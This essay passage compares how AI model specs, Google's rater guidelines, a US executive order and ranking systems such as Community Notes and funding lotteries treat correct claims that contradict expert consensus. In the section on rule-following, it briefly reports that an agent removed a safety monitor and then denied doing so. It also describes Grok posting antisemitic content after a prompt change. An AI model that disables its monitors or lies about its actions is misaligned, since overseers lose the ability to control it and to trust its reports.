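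Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views and of making everyone think alike. That caution could conflict with the instruction to disagree with experts. A model that thinks an agency is wrong can probably satisfy both by giving its own estimate and the evidence, so that readers can judge.

The constitution calls this kind of confidence "calibrated". A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. This is a weak safeguard for unconventional claims, because a model can be calibrated overall and still underrate them. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 claims a 10% chance of being true, and 100 are true. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But suppose 100 of those claims are unconventional ones with strong evidence, and 60 of them are true. The model has greatly underrated these claims,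 but the error doesn't show up in the total because it has slightly overrated the other 900, of which only 40 are true.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that on factual questions, the model should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On topics with several perspectives, it should present the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures differ for a correct but unconventional claim. If 5% of specialists accept a claim that the evidence makes 50% likely, a model would give the claim 5% of the answer if it considered only acceptance and half if it considered only evidence. The *Model Spec* does not explain how to combine the two measures. Acceptance also partly reflects the evidence, so a model that weighs both separately may count the same evidence twice.

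Other passages in the 2025 text protect dissent. Under them, refusing to discuss a polarising topic counts as endorsing the "status quo narrative", and withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counts as a form of lying. The facts in an answer should also stay the same when the user has stated an opinion, which rules out changing them to flatter an amateur theorist.

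On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the new main headings with those of the August version. "Seek the truth together", which had covered objectivity, is no longer a main heading, and "Be honest and transparent" is now one of the five values.

The change in substance seems small. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one. The 2025 Model Spec also required an explicit instruction to override objectivity.

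Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but regrets that the new one drops an instruction to be curious. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. An unsettled scientific dispute is often such a situation.

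The clearest difference between the two companies is that Anthropic explicitly says Claude may disagree with official bodies, while OpenAI's 2025 text relies on "reliable sources". During a pandemic, most people would count the WHO among the most reliable sources.

### Google's instructions to its raters

Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* are written for human raters, not models. They set higher standards for pages on topics that could affect someone's health, finances or safety, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. The edition in force in June 2020 said that high-quality pages on scientific topics should represent "well-established scientific consensus on issues where such consensus exists". Later editions tell raters to give the lowest rating to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus.

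Google uses the ratings to judge proposed changes to its search engine, so a low rating does not directly move a page down the results. Suppose a change would raise pages by dissenting scientists on a thousand medical queries. Raters who follow the guidelines would score many of the new results lower, the average would fall, and Google would be less likely to adopt the change. Most of the pages this keeps down are probably wrong, and some are dangerous. But a correct dissenting page would also lose visibility, and its author would have no decision about that page to appeal.

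The condition "where such consensus exists" should protect open questions, but it depends on raters noticing that a question is open, and most raters are not specialists in the subject. A rater who checks health agencies' websites may easily mistake an agency's position for a consensus among scientists.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids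 developers to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle would suit a correct unconventional claim well, since it does not mention consensus. But the order does not set up a body to settle disputed facts, so the government, as the customer, makes the first judgement of what is true or neutral. Agencies write the principles into their contracts. If an agency believes a vendor has broken them, it can end the contract after allowing time to fix the problem, and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The vendor could contest that decision.

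In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, model documentation and user guidance, and must give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. These requirements make a vendor's choices easier to see, but they do not help an agency decide whether a disputed answer is true.

Supporters of the order can point to a real failure it describes, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. They argue that a government should not pay for tools that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, and that the order leaves private customers free to buy whatever they like. The order also lets vendors meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the model.

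Critics reply that the order is not neutral, because it lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of DEI. Researchers study both and disagree about them, so a model that summarised the research fairly might look biased to an official who relied on the list. Critics also expect companies to adjust the models they sell to everyone, because a separate version for the government is expensive. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the companies to resist.

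The origin of COVID-19 shows how practice could differ from the two principles. The White House and WHO's advisers favour different answers. A model that called the question open would follow the order's rule on uncertainty, but an agency could still object that the model contradicted the government. There is no good public evidence that an agency has rejected a model for such an answer.

### Telling Grok to be politically incorrect

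The simplest remedy for excessive deference is to tell a model to dissent. xAI came close to doing this with Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Around 6 July 2025, the company added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

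On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness that day. On 12 July it blamed a separate update, active for about 16 hours, that had brought other instructions into use, although the sequence of events had made the removed line look responsible. The other instructions told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it had identified them by testing individual lines.

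That explanation is plausible, because a chatbot told to match the tone of an extremist's post will tend to produce extremism. But xAI investigated itself, and had an interest in blaming a short-lived mistake rather than a deliberate policy. Grok had also drawn criticism for remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood the weekend before the update. The published line may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of the others using the public record.

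Read literally, Grok's published line resembles Anthropic's instruction to disagree with experts when there is good reason. Both allow unwelcome claims only when the evidence supports them, and both leave the model to judge whether it does. But Grok's line also names a kind of claim. A statement's offensiveness has almost no bearing on its truth, so a model that learns to favour offensive claims will accept more false ones without getting any better at finding true ones.

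### One question from June 2020

Suppose a user had asked in June 2020 whether COVID-19 spreads through the air, when WHO still denied this except during certain medical procedures. Only Google's text existed then. The answers below are interpretations of what each text seems to require, not outputs from any model.

| Text | What it would seem to require |
|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Say that airborne spread is plausible and perhaps important indoors, explain that WHO disagrees, and give the evidence on both sides |
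| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Give most space to WHO's view, present the best case for airborne spread, and call the evidence incomplete |
| Google's guidelines | Give high ratings to WHO's page, and to a page by aerosol scientists only if the rater sees that no consensus exists |
| The US executive order | Acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete and contradictory |
| Grok's July 2025 line | State that airborne spread is likely if Grok considers it well substantiated |

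The October 2026 Model Spec defaults to objectivity, so it would probably lead to much the same answer as the 2025 text. A model following either could have mentioned ventilation and masks as sensible precautions, which would have been more useful to the reader than a judgment on whether the word "airborne" was correct. Under the US order, the answer might also have depended on the customer. The CDC had not yet accepted the importance of aerosols, so it could have regarded a model that stressed them as inaccurate.

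Anthropic's text gives the best result here because WHO was wrong. If the officials were right and the model misread the evidence, the same freedom to disagree would lead it to state an error confidently. Peter Duesberg also believed he had good reason to disagree with the experts when he mistakenly rejected the consensus that HIV causes AIDS.

These rules also apply more directly to how a model reports its beliefs than to how it forms them. In June 2020, the view that droplets spread the virus appeared on far more web pages than the aerosol studies did. A model trained on those pages might sincerely estimate a 10% chance that the virus was airborne. Reporting that estimate would be honest under all of these texts, even though the estimate would be too low.

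### Whether models follow the rules

Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI likewise says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

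*SpecEval* (2025) tested compliance more systematically. It split developers' published rules into separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had AI models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. When the judge is the developer's own model, the test checks whether the developer's rules, its model's answers and its model's judgements agree. But the test will miss excessive deference to official positions if the model and the judge share it.

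OpenAI has also measured political bias in ChatGPT. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defined bias and mainly tested for behaviours such as expressing personal opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. A model could avoid all three and still give a well-supported minority claim too little credence.

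Two experiments described earlier are more relevant to the rules on honesty. Claude Opus 5 was poorly calibrated on biology hypotheses, and research assistants from both companies gave vague answers about questions they had judged to be open. The vague answers break the spirit of Anthropic's rule on vagueness, though there is no evidence that the vagueness was deliberate.

No published test seems to measure whether models follow the most important rule here, the one about evidence that conflicts with an official position. Such a test would not be hard to build. A researcher could invent a disease and a health agency, so that the model could not remember the answer, and present the same studies in three versions. In the first, the agency would deny airborne spread after examining the studies. In the second, it would repeat a denial it had made before the studies appeared, and in the third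 it would say nothing. A calibrated model should lower its estimate of the chance of airborne spread most in the first version. If the model lowered its estimate just as much in the second, it would be deferring to the agency's status, regardless of its written rules about evidence.

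## Ranking and review systems designed to keep minority claims visible

Rules about expert consensus affect what a model says about a claim, but people cannot test a claim they never see. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument for keeping unpopular claims visible. A silenced opinion may be true, and authorities who silence it assume that they cannot be wrong. Even if the opinion is false, arguing with it helps people understand more clearly why the accepted view is right.

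Mill anticipated the objection that governments have to act on their best judgement even though it may be wrong. He agreed, but thought people may rely on an opinion only while everyone remains free to refute it. By this standard, a health agency in March 2020 could tell people to keep their distance, but a platform that deleted arguments for airborne spread would have removed the means of finding out that the advice was incomplete.

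Mill was writing about censorship, whereas most filters rank claims, and something has to come last. His argument doesn't settle how much attention an unlikely claim should get. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats that as a problem in arithmetic. A group of chemists wants the structure of a molecule and has two methods, only one of which can work. In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds is:

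chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, n is the number of people using it, and k sets how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 60% for one method and 30% for the other. If all 20 use the better method, they succeed 59% of the time. If 12 use it and 8 use the other, they succeed 79% of the time, because the last few people add almost nothing to a method that many others are already using.

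Ambition can produce a similar split among researchers. Kitcher supposes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, so the less crowded method attracts some researchers. In this example, 15 would settle on the more crowded method and 5 on the other, with a 76% chance of success.

The argument is much weaker when the second method is unlikely to work. If it has only a 2% chance of working, the best split gives it one or two chemists and raises the group's chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. People can do this for a counterexample in algebra but not for most medical claims.

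The distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it is still useful for designing filters. In the 1930s, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing continental drift when the case against it looked strong, and Kitcher thinks geology benefited. An AI system could likewise give a claim a 2% chance of being right and still show it to someone able to test it.

### How Community Notes balances two camps

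The largest working system designed to stop a majority from deciding everything is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees, using this model:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

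The rater term adjusts for people who are generous or harsh with every note. The algorithm works out the viewpoints from past ratings alone, and they closely match left and right politics. When one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint product accounts for the difference, and the note term stays low. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that approval from both camps raises the note term. In the original design, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note appears if its note term is at least 0.40 and counts as "not helpful" at −0.08 or below.

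Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 100 have a viewpoint of +1. The constant is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and all raters choose either 1 or 0.

| Note | Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | Overall approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 | −0.5 | Does not appear |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | Appears |
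| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | −0.1 | 0 | "Not helpful" |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one, which matches the ratings. The algorithm ranks B above A, although A would have won a simple vote. The camp with 900 members therefore cannot get its notes accepted without support from the other camp.

Note C could be correct even though nearly everyone doubts it. Its few supporters come equally from both camps, so the model has no difference of viewpoint to adjust for, and C fails just as it would in a simple vote. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X represents viewpoint on a single dimension, which can balance only two camps. Scientific disputes often divide people along other lines. In 2020 the aerosol scientists were a minority among specialists, and nothing suggests they all belonged to one political side.

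The system could even work against minority claims. If it had existed in March 2020, both camps would probably have approved of a note citing WHO under an aerosol scientist's post.

### Accuracy, delay and missing notes

The notes that appear are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The reviewers presumably judged accuracy by current medical knowledge, so the figure is little help in assessing claims that contradict that knowledge. Miller and colleagues run the system for X's owner, though outside researchers did the vaccine study.

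Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Part of the delay comes from a penalty, left out of the example above, that pulls every note's term towards zero. This is equivalent to adding about nine neutral ratings to each note. With the penalty, Note B would score only 0.32 after its first 10 ratings and would need 18 ratings in total to appear.

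The penalty works like a sceptical prior, which is reasonable as long as more evidence keeps arriving, but often it does not. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the main algorithm's other tests. About a third would have appeared if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. A filter can therefore keep a good claim hidden because nobody looks at it again, even if the claim was never found to be wrong.

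Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes. A broad sample of raters graded these additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X's algorithm published. The rule still would not publish Note C, because its standard comes from notes that raters liked.

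*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. Once a note was visible, people who usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings, which seems to explain many of the disappearances. The study measured support for the notes, not their accuracy, so some of those that disappeared may have deserved removal.

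X's rules also prevent the system from displaying notes that confirm a doubted post is true, though contributors may write them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 47,899 requests from early 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check a post. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. X could not display the 2,981 notes that contributors had written to confirm posts users had questioned.

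Grok is a weak standard of truth. Wack and Warren cite a study in which an earlier version agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. Even if the share of posts that Grok judged true is far from the real share, Community Notes corrects people who believe false posts and offers almost nothing to people who doubt true ones. In 2022, X stopped giving a status to notes confirming that a post was accurate, because raters often said the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating these notes but not displaying them. In Community Notes' favour, fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged true carried a note calling them misleading.

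### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes has risen by 86%. One system, their own Community Writer, supplied 52% of the notes that raters approved in June 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argues that a project meant to give power to users now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

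Raters seem to like the AI notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 18.0% of AI notes appeared in the first seven months, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months and found that its 1,614 notes earned better ratings than human notes from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. A smaller share of their notes appeared (13% against 18%), probably because X gave AI writers access to posts later and the notes collected fewer ratings. AI has not made rating much faster. R Street Institute found that the median time from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones.

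The Community Writer adds a filter before any person rates a note. Its developers trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful before, and other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. One of these compares each draft with 100 notes that raters recently approved and 100 that they recently rejected. During four weeks in June, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest feed and submitted notes on only 8,981. It can also delete a submitted note after as few as three ratings.

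Most discarded drafts were probably poor, and the filtering saves volunteers a lot of work. But a model trained on past approval will tend to discard correct notes that people would doubt at first. Nobody knows how often this happens. X could find out by submitting a random 1% of the discarded drafts and having specialists check them, since raters would apply the same standard that the filter learned.

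### Lotteries, champions and results-blind journals

Research funders have tried other ways of protecting unlikely ideas. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) think that many methods that look good in mathematical models, such as keeping scientists apart, are impractical or unethical. They think it is more promising for funders to coordinate research topics. In *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023) caution that variety helps most with hard problems and can waste effort when a field has good reason to agree.

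A lottery is the simplest of these schemes. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for some exploratory grants. Assessors check that each proposal is workable and could change its field, and the council draws winners at random from those that pass. Suppose 100 proposals pass, there is money for 20, and reviewers would have ranked the 10 unconventional ones last. Ranking would fund none of those 10, while a random draw would fund two on average.

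A funding lottery passes over some excellent proposals. This matters less if reviewers can't tell good proposals from slightly better ones, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest they often can't. A funder could limit the loss by choosing the clear favourites in the usual way and drawing lots only among the rest. There is little evidence yet on whether projects chosen by lot produce more discoveries.

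Denmark's Villum Foundation has tried letting a single reviewer back a proposal that the others dislike. Suppose each of five independent reviewers would champion 20% of correct long shots and 5% of wrong ones. At least one reviewer would then champion 67% of the correct ones and 23% of the wrong ones, while a majority vote would pass about 6% and 0.1%. Among a thousand claims, 20 of them correct, championing would pass 13 correct claims and 222 wrong ones, while a majority vote would pass about one of each. Limiting each reviewer to one nomination would reduce the number of claims that pass.

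Letting one reviewer champion a proposal works only if at least one reviewer likes it. Reviewers in the medical-school grant competition disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about others, so lone enthusiasts may be rarer than the scheme's designers assume.

Some journals protect unwelcome results by deciding whether to publish a study before it has any results. In this format, called Registered Reports, reviewers judge the question and methods, and the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds. Mahoney's experiment suggests why this could help, since referees who saw no results were more willing to recommend the manuscript than those who saw unwelcome ones.

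Registered Reports do seem to change what gets published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared psychology papers in 2021 and found that the first hypothesis held up in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of Registered Reports. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Committing to an analysis in advance should also reduce false positives, so this is a rare design that may let through more unwelcome findings without letting through more wrong ones. But reviewers can still reject a question they find absurd, and the format would not have helped Wegener, because his evidence already existed.

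### Options for AI filters

An AI reviewer could give one score for soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the claim) and another for how well the claim fits earlier work. A single overall score hides the difference between a careful study with a surprising result and a careless one with a familiar result. The drawback is that wrong claims with no visible flaw would score well for soundness. Eddy Palmer's report of finding no bacteria in stomachs would have looked sound to anyone who didn't question the stain.

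The AAAI-26 system examined correctness and significance in separate stages, but it gave no scores, and nobody tested whether the separation helped unconventional papers. Asking for separate scores may not be enough, because a model's judgment of the conclusion can affect its assessment of the evidence. Familiar biology often misled Claude Opus 5 in the fictional-laboratory puzzles, even when it was prompted to put the problem in formal terms. Hiding the results while the model scores the methods, as Registered Reports do, would be a stronger safeguard. It would also be easy to test by giving a model the same paper with and without its results in separate sessions.

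A filter can show when reviewers disagree. Scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 have the same average as four scores of 6, but only the first set shows an editor that something needs investigating. Showing disagreement does not by itself let more claims through, and readers may take one eccentric objection as a sign that experts are split. Putting an estimated probability beside the dissent would reduce that risk. The approach also needs reviewers who really differ. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies on AI panels, and none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores. Wording is easier to improve, as Zyskind showed by rebuilding answers to open research questions, but nobody seems to have tested whether displaying dissent helps people recognise correct minority claims.

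A filter could also reserve some places for low-ranked claims that pass a soundness check. The strict filter described at the start rejected 14 of 20 correct claims and about 970 of 980 wrong ones. Suppose the check passes 80% of the rejected correct claims and 20% of the rejected wrong ones. The reserved places would then draw on about 11 correct claims and 194 wrong ones, or roughly 17 wrong claims for each correct one. Without the check, which is closer to how *Medical Hypotheses* worked, the ratio would be 69 to 1. Even a ratio of 17 to 1 is far too high for medical advice to patients, but it may be acceptable for a list that specialists read to find experiments to run.

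The closest test of an AI system is in *From Replication to Redesign*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and combined the results into one ranking. The top-ranked papers later averaged 20.00 citations, slightly more than the 19.36 for the papers the conference accepted. When the model scored papers one at a time, the papers it chose averaged only 11.41.

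But the ranking favoured less novel topics and prestigious institutions, and it accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, where human reviewers had accepted 50%. Zhang and colleagues then fixed each research area's share of places at the level human reviewers had chosen. The average fell by about 5%, to 18.97 citations, which is a small loss for protecting whole fields. However, the quota didn't specifically protect claims that contradict specialists, and citations don't show which papers were right.

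Giving authors reasons for a rejection and a way to appeal helps when the rejection rests on a mistake they can point out. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that developers can test only a small sample of an AI system's decisions, so finding the other mistakes depends on people being able to contest them. It proposes treating AI as one source of judgement among many, with journalists, experts and other intermediaries correcting it and each other. People with wrong theories are often the most persistent, so a filter could require each appeal to identify a specific error or add new evidence. It should send the appeal to a person or a different model, because the original model may repeat its mistake. No published experiment appears to have measured how many correct and incorrect claims such an appeals process would let through.

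Keeping records of rejected claims doesn't let any wrong claims through until someone reopens a case. A useful record would include the claim, the reason for rejecting it, the model version, and any official statement the decision was based on. Community Notes comes closest to this, because X publishes the notes it never displayed, as well as their ratings. Laprevotte could test a new rule on past decisions only because those records exist.

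Specialists can also use the records to estimate how often a filter rejects correct claims, by judging a random sample of old rejections again with later evidence. The sample has to be large. If 14 of the strict filter's 984 rejections were correct, a sample of 100 would include none of them more than a fifth of the time, while a sample of 500 would almost certainly include several. The specialists would need to judge the claims without seeing the filter's original decision.
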